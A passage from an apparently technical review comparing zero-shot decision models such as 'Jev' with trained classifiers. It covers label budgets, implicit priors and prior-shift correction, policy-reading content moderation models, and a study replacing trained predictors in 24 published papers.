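Iqbal and colleagues trained DeBERTa on samples of 100 to 5,000 labelled texts and on each full training set. They also tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open decoder, with a memory-saving form of LoRA on 100, 500 and 2,500 labels. A third classifier only counted words and pairs of words. They considered Jev overtaken once the whole 95% interval for the difference in macro-F1 lay above zero. A range of 100–250 means that the lead was unclear with 100 labels and clear with 250:

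| Dataset | DeBERTa | Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 100–250 | 100 or fewer | 500–1,000 |
| FPB | 250–500 | 100 or fewer | never |
| TREC-6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 | never |
| HWU64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 | never |
| CLINC150 | never | 500–2,500 | never |

With 250 labels, DeBERTa was already 8.9 points ahead of Jev on hate speech. On CLINC150, DeBERTa was 76 points behind with 100 labels, which left 50 of the 150 intents without an example. Even with the full training set, about 100 examples per intent, it was only 0.4 points ahead, and the interval for that difference included zero.

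Qwen needed far fewer labels. With 100 labels, it was only 3 points behind Jev on each intent dataset, probably because it could already read the names and descriptions of the options. With 2,500 labels, it was ahead on all five datasets, although its lead on CLINC150 was 0.4 points.

These budgets understate the labels used, because Iqbal and colleagues chose learning rates and the best version of each model on a separate set of 498 to 2,994 labelled texts. Perez and colleagues argue that labels used to choose a prompt are training data, and the same reasoning applies to the labels used for these choices. In a rerun that used a fifth of each budget to make them, DeBERTa's crossing points stayed the same, but its score on financial news with 100 labels fell from 0.64 to 0.51. On CLINC150, Qwen drew level with Jev instead of overtaking it.

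Word counts can still be enough when the labels follow one person's habits. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, used 587 labelled emails from a single inbox to train a word-counting classifier and two small decision models. On whether an email needed a reply, whether it needed action within 48 hours and whether it was noise, the word-counting classifier averaged 93.1% accuracy, against 90.4% and 89.9% for the decision models. The larger decision model was 3.3 points ahead on the type of email, but the test had only 135 emails, so this lead could easily be chance.

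### Why the crossing point varies

In these five datasets, the crossing point rises with the number of classes. Iqbal and colleagues did not test why, but they suggest that a fixed budget gives each class fewer examples when there are more classes. A budget of 2,500 labelled examples comes to about 17 per intent on CLINC150 but 833 per class on hate speech. They also point out that Jev leaves little room for improvement on CLINC150, where it scores 0.978, and a lot on hate speech, where it scores 0.514. The datasets also differ in subject and text length, so the results can't separate these explanations.

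They did check one technical explanation. The original training schedule stopped too early for DeBERTa at intermediate budgets on the intent datasets. The rerun also changed this schedule, and DeBERTa's score on CLINC150 with 1,000 labels rose from 0.52 to 0.77, but the crossing points did not move.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) reports that an encoder learning to find personal data needed more examples when it had to distinguish 17 types than when it only had to separate personal data from everything else. This is consistent with the explanation that a model needs a certain number of examples for each class, though distinguishing 17 types is also a harder task.

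More classes don't always mean that a trained model needs more labels. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found the opposite pattern. Encoders overtook the best zero-shot model with 30 to 40 labels on four datasets with 4 to 14 classes, but they needed 350 on three datasets with two classes and 4,250 on a fourth two-class dataset.

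Both studies include TREC-6. In Pecher and colleagues' 2024 study, the encoders' average score passed the best zero-shot model's at 30 labels, while DeBERTa needed about 765 to pass Jev. DeBERTa is newer and larger than the BERT and RoBERTa models in the 2024 study, so a weaker trained model probably doesn't explain the increase. Most of it probably comes from better zero-shot models, which supports the explanation based on room for improvement.

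Label misalignment may also explain why Jev loses its lead so early on hate speech. With all the training texts, the word-counting classifier scored 0.645 there, well above the best zero-shot score. Since word counts capture little of a post's meaning, the classifier probably learned which words led these annotators to choose one label over another. Iqbal and colleagues wrote their own one-sentence label descriptions for the prompts and did not test whether the annotators' guidelines would have helped.

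### The frequencies a zero-shot model implies

A trained classifier learns from its training data how common each class is. These frequencies, called its prior, affect its answers when a text is ambiguous. For a zero-shot model, we can only estimate the prior from its answers. If a model's probabilities for "hate speech" average 0.45 over a large set of posts, the model is behaving as if 45% of them were hate speech.

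Iqbal and colleagues call this average the implicit prior. Calculating it requires texts but no labels. For $L$ classes and $n$ texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the implicit prior of class $y$ is

$$\hat\pi(y) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid x_i) + \epsilon}{1 + L\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 0.001.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents a class that the model never predicts from getting a prior of zero, which would cause a division by zero later.

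The distance between the implicit prior $\hat\pi$ and the true frequencies $\pi$ is half the sum of their absolute differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |\hat\pi(y) - \pi(y)|$. This is the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the two to match. For Jev, the distance was 0.014 on CLINC150, 0.184 on financial news and 0.232 on hate speech. The five zero-shot systems ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 on financial news and from 0.23 to 0.27 on hate speech.

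Almost all of the gap between Jev's implicit prior and the actual label frequencies on financial news comes from the neutral class, which makes up 59.5% of the sentences but only 41.0% of the prior. On hate speech, Jev and two open decision models gave the "hate speech" label an average probability of 44% to 58%, while annotators applied it to 30.9% of the posts, so all three models apparently use the label more broadly than the annotators did.

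### When complaints rise from 10% to 40%

Iqbal and colleagues open with a bank that sorts messages automatically and passes a message to a human if the model is less than 90% confident. Complaints made up 10% of messages when the bank chose this threshold, but 40% after a service outage.

Suppose that 90% of complaints and 10% of other messages sound angry, both before and after the outage (these two figures are invented). Before the outage, 100 messages include 9 angry complaints and 9 other angry messages, so a well-calibrated model gives an angry message a 0.50 probability of being a complaint. Only one of the 82 calm messages is a complaint, so the model gives a calm message a probability of about 0.01.

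After the outage, 100 messages include 36 angry complaints and 6 other angry messages. The correct probability that an angry message is a complaint is now 36/42, or 0.86, but the model still gives 0.50. The calm messages are a bigger problem for the bank. Four of the 58 are complaints, but none of them goes to a human because the model gives each calm message a 99% probability of not being a complaint.

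If the bank knew the new frequencies, it could multiply each class's probability by its new frequency, divide by the old one and rescale the results to add up to 1. For an angry message, this gives 0.50 × 0.40/0.10 = 2.00 for "complaint" and 0.50 × 0.60/0.90 = 0.33 for "other" before rescaling. Dividing 2.00 by their sum gives a probability of 0.86 for "complaint".

Usually nobody knows the new frequencies. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate them from unlabelled texts by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two calculations. It corrects every probability using the current estimate $\hat q$ of the frequencies, then averages the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate:

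$$\tilde p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{p(y \mid x_i)\,\hat q(y)/\hat\pi(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x_i)\,\hat q(y')/\hat\pi(y')}, \qquad \hat q_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde p(y \mid x_i).$$

The estimate starts at the old frequencies. For the bank's 42 angry and 58 calm messages, the steps are:

| Step | Estimated share of complaints | Angry message | Calm message | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
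| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 22% |
| 2 | 22% | 0.71 | 0.03 | 32% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.81 | 0.05 | 37% |
| 4 | 37% | 0.84 | 0.06 | 39% |
| Final | 40% | 0.86 | 0.07 | 40% |

The estimate settles at 40%, the true share, without anyone labelling a message. It is exact here because the model was perfectly calibrated before the outage and complaints still sound the same. A real outage would probably also change what customers write, and the correction could then fail. Iqbal and colleagues simulated their shifts by resampling the test texts, which changes only the class frequencies, so their results show the method under favourable conditions.

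### How much the correction helped

Saerens and colleagues designed the method for trained classifiers, where the label frequencies in the training data are known. Iqbal and colleagues replaced those frequencies with the implicit prior. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into 15 bands of stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of answers. Across 50 simulated shifts, EM lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech. It had no clear effect on the other three datasets.

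Recalibrating on labelled texts helped far more. This method adjusts the model's temperature and adds an offset for each class before applying EM. These are Jev's average calibration errors over a separate set of 200 shifts:

| Correction | Financial news | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.271 |
| EM with the implicit prior | 0.089 | 0.254 |
| EM with the true old frequencies | 0.172 | 0.352 |
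| Labelled recalibration, then EM | 0.038 | 0.071 |

Starting EM from the true old frequencies made the results worse. Jev overuses the label "hate speech" even when nothing has changed. If EM starts from the true frequency, it treats this overuse as an increase in hateful posts and raises the label's probabilities further. The implicit prior already includes the overuse, so EM responds only to changes from that prior.

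Correcting with an empty input, as Zhao and colleagues did, also failed on these two datasets. It lowered the macro-F1 of every zero-shot system by at least 7.6 points, and Jev's score on financial news fell from 0.752 to 0.482.

The labelled recalibration used 775 financial sentences and 1,921 posts, more labels than DeBERTa needed to overtake Jev on the same datasets. Someone with that many labels might do better to train a classifier. Fitting a single temperature is simpler and may need fewer labels. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 100 to 500 labelled examples. On requests with 20 banking intents, corrections without labels reduced the average calibration error of eleven open models from 0.251 to 0.223, and fitting the temperature then reduced it to 0.088.

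The shifts did less damage than the bank example suggests. Averaged over 2,000 shifts, Jev's calibration error grew by at most one point more than DeBERTa's on any dataset. Jev's overconfidence before any shift was a larger problem. On hate speech, it gave at least 90% confidence to its answers on 45.5% of the posts, but only 67.4% of those answers were right. A few shifts were much worse than average. One raised the error rate by 22 points among the hate speech answers that passed Jev's confidence threshold.

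### Does training a model for decisions help?

Iqbal and colleagues also compared two open decision models with the general language models they were built on. Nimble-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with a LoRA adapter trained on 2,676 synthetic examples. On the intent datasets, the adapter reduced calibration error by 1.2 and 4.2 points and raised macro-F1 on CLINC150 by 0.7 points. On financial news, it lowered macro-F1 by 12.0 points and increased calibration error by 9.6 points.

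The loss came mainly from neutral sentences. Nimble-9B labelled 285 of the 565 neutral sentences positive, compared with 159 for Qwen3.5-9B. The annotators had judged the news from an investor's point of view, and Iqbal and colleagues suggest that the synthetic examples may have taught the adapter a different definition of positive news, though they could not test this without Nimble's training data. If so, the training introduced label misalignment. The loss shrank to 6 to 8 points with two plainer prompt formats.

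Tev1-4B's advantage over its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, on financial news depended on the prompt format. Tev1-4B scored 10.0 points higher when both models received the prompt in Tev1's own format. In two plainer formats, Qwen3.5-4B improved from 0.635 to 0.731 and 0.722, and the advantage disappeared. Tev1-4B also scored 2.5 and 2.8 points above Qwen3.5-4B on the intent datasets, but nobody has repeated those comparisons in another format.

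Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, make a stronger case for decision training. They tuned four open models with LoRA on 261,561 decisions and raised their scores by 7.8 to 15.7 points on a 100-point scale that combines accuracy and calibration. The best reached 89.0, against 80.1 for Jev. But they built the test themselves, and the same program generated about a quarter of its questions and part of the training data. On public datasets, their tuned models were only comparable to Jev. One of the models, Gemma 4 31B, had scored 79.6 on their test before tuning, so much of Jev's ability may already exist in ordinary language models.

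Training on labels from the task itself was more reliable than general decision training. With 500 labels, the LoRA-tuned Qwen3.5-4B beat Tev1-4B on all five of Iqbal and colleagues' datasets. Its lead ranged from 0.7 points on CLINC150 to 18.0 on hate speech. When the 500 labels were also used to choose the settings, only the lead on CLINC150 became uncertain.

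## Content moderation from a written policy

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and removing or restricting them. These rules are long and change often. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the social network Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's. Several developers have therefore trained language models to apply whatever policy is included in the request. This training is a narrower form of the general decision training that raised scores on some of Iqbal and colleagues' datasets and lowered them on others.

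### A model trained to apply any policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights. Each request contains a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning before stating whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests, for example, that a video game forum could write its own policy for posts about cheating.

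OpenAI made the two models by fine-tuning gpt-oss, its general-purpose open models, using an approach it had developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. During training, Safety Reasoner labelled texts under a policy and received a reward when its judgment matched a human expert's. Gold labels therefore shaped the weights, but the aim was to teach the model to work out a label from a policy, so that a developer could later change the policy without retraining. This puts gpt-oss-safeguard between a plain prompted model and a classifier trained for one policy. As with decision models, using it for the game forum would still be zero-shot.

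A model could do well in such training by memorising what "hate" or "harassment" usually covers. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. Its developers edited the rules in their training data, for example by adding an exemption, and relabelled the same content under the edited rules. A model that ignored the edit would then give the wrong answer.

### Multi-policy accuracy

OpenAI's technical report on the two models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), describes an internal test that gave them several policies at once. A text counts as wrong if the model mislabels it under any one policy, which is as strict as the scoring in Meher's test on terrorist attacks. Even good models score low on such a test. If a model is right with probability $a$ on each of $k$ policies and its errors are independent, its multi-policy accuracy is $a^k$. With 90% accuracy on each of seven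 policies, that is $0.9^7$, or 48%.

OpenAI also tested the models on two public datasets, for which it reports F1 in percent:

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
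| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

If errors were independent across policies, getting every policy right for 46.3% of texts would correspond to an accuracy of about 86% on each policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies or texts the test contained. The smaller model's lead of 0.4 points over gpt-5-thinking could easily be due to chance.

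The gain from training is clearer, at 14 points for the larger model and 12 for the smaller. But the policies and gold labels were OpenAI's own, and OpenAI doesn't state whether it trained the models on the same policies. If it did, the models may have learned how OpenAI's experts apply those policies as well as how to follow a policy in general.

The differences are smaller on the public datasets. OpenAI had published the 2022 dataset with a paper on its earlier moderation classifier. To test the models on it, OpenAI gave them its internal policies, one of which it had adapted. For ToxicChat, a set of messages from users to an open chatbot, OpenAI used a short prompt adapted from its own policies, and both safeguard models scored slightly below gpt-5-thinking.

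None of the six models in the table is a classifier trained for one policy. OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that they may be preferable for complex risks. It doesn't name the classifiers or datasets or give any scores, so estimating the size of the advantage requires other studies.

### Trained and policy-reading models on the same posts

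*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with a prompted one. The researchers, who work for Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social network RedNote, collected 50,000 posts about relations between men and women. Twenty moderators sorted the posts into four levels of risk. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B on 40,000 of the posts and also prompted the same model zero-shot with information about the policy. On 5,000 test posts, precision and recall both averaged about 77% for the fine-tuned model and 50% for the prompted one.

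In SLM-Mod, an earlier study of 150,000 Reddit comments, fine-tuned models with fewer than 15 billion weights also outperformed zero-shot models. On average, their accuracy was 11.5% higher and their recall 25.7% higher, according to *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026).

Trained moderation models often lose this advantage when the policy differs from the one they learned. Meta trained Llama Guard on a fixed list of harms. When Majumdar and colleagues tested it on 1,000 random Bluesky posts, it scored an F1 of 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it is based on, scored 0.44 with the same policy. However, a fixed list is not always worse, since Llama Guard beat the prompted Qwen model by 9 points on the RedNote posts.

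Training a model to accept different policies doesn't guarantee success either. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights, trained on about 54 million samples. It reached an F1 of 91.3% on its developers' own test of new criteria. On the random Bluesky posts, it flagged 34%, while human annotators judged 2.7% unsafe. It scored 0.13 on these posts, against 0.35 for a general Mistral model.

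Gemini 3.5 was the best model on those posts, with an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own system, which combines automated classifiers with human moderators, scored 0.22. The sample contained only about two dozen unsafe posts. Bluesky caught about three of them with no false alarms, while Gemini caught about 16 with 13 false alarms. A platform that wants to avoid removing harmless posts might reasonably prefer Bluesky's result.

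Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, compared several kinds of model on two sets of user-written rules. Their own set, AdaptiveSafety, asks whether the recorded actions of an AI agent broke a policy with up to 100 rules. DynaBench, from the developers of the policy-reading model DynaGuard, covers conversations. About half the examples in each set are violations:

| Model | How it was trained | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
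|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | fixed list of harms | 58.9% | 51.9% |
| DynaGuard-8B | to read policies | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | to read policies, with AdaptiveSafety's training examples | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | general language model | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Jev | decision model | 82.4% | 83.6% |

Qwen3Guard found only 6 of the 267 violations in DynaBench, although its prompt contained the rules. AdaGuard scored 7 points higher than Jev on the test built by AdaGuard's developers and 7 points lower on the other test. Models that read a written policy also seem to gain a good deal from labelled examples that resemble the test. Part of that gain may come from familiarity with the kind of text rather than from learning how annotators interpret the rules.

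Past decisions can also help without any training, and in one test they helped more than the written policy. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* gave Jev 41 of Facebook's hate speech rules and asked which rule, if any, a sentence broke. Jev chose the right answer for 29.4% of the sentences. Adding the five most similar past decisions to the request raised this to 51.6%. With the past decisions but not the text of the rules, Jev scored 52.5%, though it then had fewer rules to choose from.

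### Adding one exemption

Suppose the game forum bans every post that discusses cheats, then decides to allow posts that report a cheat without explaining how to get or use it. A player writes, "Someone is using a hack to see through walls. Please fix this." The new rule allows this post, which the old one banned. A classifier trained on the forum's old decisions never receives the new rule, and those decisions put reports and cheating guides in the same category.

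Assume that the classifier had 30,000 training posts, 1,800 of them about cheats, and that a moderator needs half a minute to reread each one. (The forum and these numbers are invented.)

| Before the new rule applies | Policy-reading model | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | add a sentence to the policy | add a sentence to the moderators' guidelines |
| Old labels | leave them | reread 1,800 posts, about 15 hours |
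| Weights | leave them | train again, perhaps a few hours |
| Test | label 200 posts under the new rule | label the same 200 posts |

The trained classifier will keep removing reports of cheats until the forum has finished all this, unless a person checks them first. The policy-reading model could apply the exemption to the next post, but a careful forum would run the test first. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that a platform can adapt only as quickly as it can write, evaluate and try out the new wording.

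A model may ignore a change to its written policy, just as some decision models ignored a definition that conflicted with an option's name. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking content that broke a policy and deleting only the rules it broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases. The general model Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when the researchers changed the order of the rules. It had apparently learned which content is usually forbidden better than it had learned to check content against the rules provided.

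Lu and colleagues tested how a policy change affected their fine-tuned model by adding four exemptions, including one for factual posts about a single person. The exemptions changed the labels of a fifth of the posts. The model's average precision and recall fell from about 77% to 65%. It would have lost up to 15 points by continuing to apply the old policy, so the fall is roughly what one would expect without retraining. It was still 19 points ahead of the prompted model, which fell from 50% to 46%. That comparison is unfair to the prompted model, because its prompt apparently did not include the exemptions, which the researchers used only to construct the test.

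Their own system, CaseLaw, fell only from 84% to 83% after the change. CaseLaw classifies a post by finding the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 past cases and taking a vote among their labels. Adapting it meant updating the labels of the affected cases, perhaps 8,000 if the changes were evenly spread. This avoids retraining, but the forum's moderators would still have to do the 15 hours of rereading.

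### Rare harms and readable reasons

A written policy is also useful when a platform has few examples to train on. A moderator would have to read about 18,500 random posts to collect 500 violations of any kind at the rate Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky. Searches and user reports can shorten this work, but a type of scam that appeared last week may have only a handful of examples anywhere. Examples of common harms are easier to find, and on hate speech, Iqbal and colleagues' trained encoder overtook Jev with at most 250 labels.

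OpenAI's other main argument is that a developer can read the model's reasoning. If gpt-oss-safeguard removes the report about the wall hack, its reasoning may show that it overlooked the exemption, and the forum can then reword the policy. A score of 0.93 from an ordinary classifier wouldn't show what went wrong. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a later model that can write a short explanation citing the violated categories when a reviewer needs one.

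A model's written reasons are not fully reliable. OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can include invented material, such as language that doesn't reflect the policy in the request. Even an accurate explanation may not settle a dispute. Majumdar and colleagues had two models justify their labels with excerpts from Bluesky's policy. When the labels differed, two of the researchers judged which was better, but their agreement score was only 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For one crude post about Christ, one model's stated reason was intolerance and the other's was rudeness. Neumann and colleagues argue that users must be able to appeal and that a model can't be held accountable, so it should only assist human moderators.

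### Cost and delay

Reasoning about every post is slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. For topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to select the relevant content. Safety Reasoner reviews only what they select, so OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible. In some cases, OpenAI lets content through immediately and intervenes later if the review finds a problem.

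Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4, an open model, processed about 49 posts with images per minute when the prompt contained Bluesky's full policy. They collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or about 2,600 a minute, so keeping up would have taken more than 50 copies of their set-up. Text-only posts would reduce that number.

Smaller models can cut the delay. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report that an encoder with 0.3 billion weights performed nearly as well as models with 7 to 27 billion on nine safety benchmarks and answered up to 17 times faster. It receives the names of the tasks and labels with each text, but no long policy. Li and colleagues kept the policy but replaced most of the written reasoning with ten internal steps. Their model ran about 11 times faster than a Qwen model that reasons in words, but it gives reviewers only the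 numbers of the violated rules, with no explanation.

Whether the written policy saves money depends on how often the rules change and how many posts arrive. Labelling Majumdar and colleagues' 4,000 posts with Gemini cost up to $49, or 1.2 cents each. If the forum pays its moderators $30 an hour, the 15 hours of rereading cost $450, enough for Gemini to label about 37,000 posts. A forum with 1,000 posts a day would take more than a month to spend that much on Gemini, while a platform with a million posts a day would spend it in less than an hour.

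## Trained predictors replaced in 24 published studies

Researchers who compare prompting with training usually build both systems themselves, so a weak classifier or a careless prompt can decide the result. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (November 2026), Marek Šuppa and Jaroslav Kopčan reduced the risk of a weak classifier by using published methods, which their developers had good reason to make work well. For each of 24 papers, Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the model that produced the labels, scores or rankings with Jev and compared the results with the published ones.

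### Choosing the papers and writing the questions

Šuppa and Kopčan started from 18,201 papers that four leading conferences on language technology published between January 2024 and September 2026. A paper qualified if its model chose from a fixed list, scale or set of candidates, and if its data and label descriptions were good enough to rebuild the test. They selected 24 papers before running any model. Because they picked 15 of these as likely hard cases, the overall share of successes doesn't indicate how often a prompt would be enough across the field. The differences between kinds of task are more informative.

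Of the 24 papers, 23 provided a usable comparison, with 46 English test sets in total. Šuppa and Kopčan call this collection TDM-Gauntlet. For each test set, they wrote one question for Jev. They took the instructions from the paper's prompt or annotation guidelines and copied the paper's definition of each label word for word into the options. If the original model had been given only label names, they gave Jev only the names too.

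Some tasks did not fit into one question. One had 352 possible relations between two people or things in a sentence, so Jev chose from each half of the list and then answered a final question. To rank 737 hacking techniques, it gave a yes-or-no probability for each one.

Jev "directly replaces" a paper's method if it scores higher on the paper's own metric, or at most half a point lower. Jev does not use the training labels in this comparison.

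### Twelve matches in 46 test sets

Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 test sets. On another 17 it scored below the method but did at least as well as the prompted language model that the paper had tested, or reached at least 80% of the method's score if the paper had tested none. On the remaining 17 it missed this second standard too. When Šuppa and Kopčan allowed for chance in the choice of test items, Jev was clearly below the published method on 30 test sets and clearly above it on 8.

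Jev replaced all 8 published methods that had not learned from their paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 that had. Two of those four had learned from only a few examples. Of the other two, one tied with Jev at 90.8 and the other lost by 0.6 points.

These four tasks show the range, with all scores on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Task | Possible labels | Metric | Jev | Published method | Paper's prompted model |
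|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of an arXiv abstract | 53 | accuracy | 79.0 | 70.2 | 54.9 |
| Role of a sentence in an Indian court judgment | 7 | macro-F1 | 52.0 | 77.0 | 8.0 |
| Attack technique in a cyber-threat report | 737 | first choice correct | 44.0 | 77.0 | – |
| Total score of a student essay | three scores from 1 to 5 | weighted kappa | 20.6 | 69.1 | 30.4 |

Any well-read person could apply the arXiv topic names, and the published method for that task was one of the two that had learned from few examples. The legal labels are fewer but harder to apply. A sentence reporting that a taxpayer defended an earlier ruling belongs under the respondent's arguments, although it could be mistaken for a statement of fact. Weighted kappa, the metric for the essays, is 0 for chance agreement and penalises a score more the further it is from the teacher's. A model that uses the scale differently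 from the teachers can therefore get a very low kappa even if it ranks the essays sensibly.

Šuppa and Kopčan also report that Jev did well on tasks with only two labels, replacing the published method on 5 of 6, but the number of labels may have little to do with this. Those five tasks were to judge whether a text is factually correct, and none of their published methods had been trained on the paper's labels. The sixth task was to judge whether advice from Reddit is safe. Its published method was trained, and Jev scored 18 points lower.

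### Causes of the 34 shortfalls

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each of the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short. The most common cause was an annotation convention that the label name does not convey, which accounted for 18 test sets from 12 papers. Very large or opaque label sets accounted for 4 and rounded probabilities for 1. The other 11 had another cause or an unclear one.

The single case of rounding was in a paper on virtual assistants, where Jev scored 0 out of 100 for a reason unrelated to understanding. The paper used a model's probabilities to shortlist possible intents for each request, and counted how often the shortlist contained exactly one intent. The method sets a cut-off low enough for the right intent to pass it on 99% of a set of labelled requests. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and it gave the right intent a probability of zero on 1.8% of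 the requests. The cut-off therefore had to be zero, so every shortlist contained all the intents. Jev's first choice was still correct for 92.6% of the requests.

The count of 18 is uncertain. A language model drafted the causes, and one of the two researchers checked them, keeping the model's answer for 27 of the 34 test sets (kappa 0.67, interval 0.44 to 0.86). The two judgments were not independent, because the researcher was working from the model's draft. Only 5 of the 18 cases were rated high confidence.

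The rule for assigning causes also defined conventions broadly. It covered any dataset whose labels depend on its guidelines, which could include most datasets labelled by people. Conventions are also hard to separate from large label sets as a cause. Three test sets use the same 737 attack techniques as labels, but Šuppa and Kopčan attributed two of the results to the number of labels and the third to conventions. Across all the tasks, Jev reached a median of 87% of the published score when there were up to ten possible answers and 61% when there were a hundred or more.

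### "Incitement to Violence"

Šuppa and Kopčan's main example of a convention comes from a dataset of tweets by American hate groups and their followers. In *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues sorted tweets that express hatred indirectly into six categories. One category, "Incitement to Violence", includes praise for known hate groups or ideologies and displays of a group's unity and power. A tweet that celebrates "white brotherhood" therefore belongs there even if it doesn't call for violence.

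In the test, 150 of 900 tweets carried this label. Jev assigned it to only 85 tweets, so it found at most 57% of those 150, and Šuppa and Kopčan conclude that it applied the label's literal meaning. Jev's macro-F1 over the six categories was 41.9, compared with 60.0 for the published method.

The example fits label misalignment, but the convention may have been stated. Šuppa and Kopčan write that Jev received only the label's name. Under their protocol, though, the question should have quoted the paper's definition, which mentions group unity and the praise of hate groups. If the request did include the definition, the error looks more like the tendency Azizi and colleagues found in decision models to follow a label's name over its definition.

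Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) obtained the published score in *SMARTER* by training a Llama model on a little over half of the available labels. They also prompted GPT-5-chat with the six definitions and no examples, and it scored 58, two points below the published score. A general language model given written definitions can evidently score much higher than Jev did with them. Their best model with all the training labels scored 67, so labels still added something that the definitions had not.

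Part of that addition may be knowledge that ElSherief and colleagues never wrote down. They found the categories too subtle for crowd workers, so they hired three research assistants and trained them over seven pilot batches by discussing disagreements. Even then, the assistants' agreement (kappa) was only 0.61, and 0.55 in a later check.

TB-Dense, another dataset in the convention group, shows that stating a rule may not be enough. Its annotators labelled how two events in a news story are ordered in time. They were to choose a specific order only if they were 80% confident that the writer meant readers to infer it, and otherwise to choose "vague". Like START's rule for attacks of unknown type, this sets a standard of evidence. Jev's question contained the 80% rule, but Jev still scored 54, about 14 points below the published method. Using 400 labelled examples to adjust how readily Jev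 gave each label raised the score to 60, since the labels were a better guide to the annotators' threshold than the stated rule.

### Stating the conventions

If missing conventions cause the errors, adding them to the question should help. To test this, Šuppa and Kopčan used questions that they had optimised on labelled data, by a search described below. In 20 sets of optimised questions, they found 65 sentences that stated a convention. They added these sentences to the original questions in one test and deleted them from the optimised questions in another.

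Adding the sentences raised the score by 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.4. Both versions had the same adjustment for how often each label occurs, so the gain came from the sentences. Deleting them from the optimised questions lowered the score by 1.3 points. That drop could be chance, and it was not clearly larger than the drop from deleting the same amount of other text. The full optimisation had added 14.4 points.

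The experiment supports the convention account, but stating the rules reproduced only about a sixth of the improvement. The gain also varied by dataset. On EZ-STANCE, where a model decides whether a tweet is for, against or neutral towards a target, two of the three sets of sentences added more than 9 points. The test did not clearly support the leading example of an unstated convention, "Incitement to Violence". On the dataset that contains it, one set changed the score by −0.8 points and the other by +2.5, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

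Optimisation also restructured the questions, corrected the label frequencies and sometimes showed Jev labelled examples, all of which could have contributed to the remaining improvement. Some of these changes may convey unwritten conventions, so counting only written rules probably understates the role of conventions. The experiment can't separate this effect from other benefits of having labels.

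Grading studies have found the same difficulty. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and three prompted language models with human raters on essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On essays by learners of English, 36% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the language models. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, but call this explanation exploratory.

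Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because the same written criteria were enough for another decision model, Perplexity's Decider. It gave the raters' exact level for 51.0% of the essay ratings, almost the same as the 51.4% that individual raters achieved against the average of the others. Jev's figures were 13% and 15% in its two set-ups. Perhaps the Decider's training happened to teach it to use the scale in a similar way to the raters.

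### Searching for better questions

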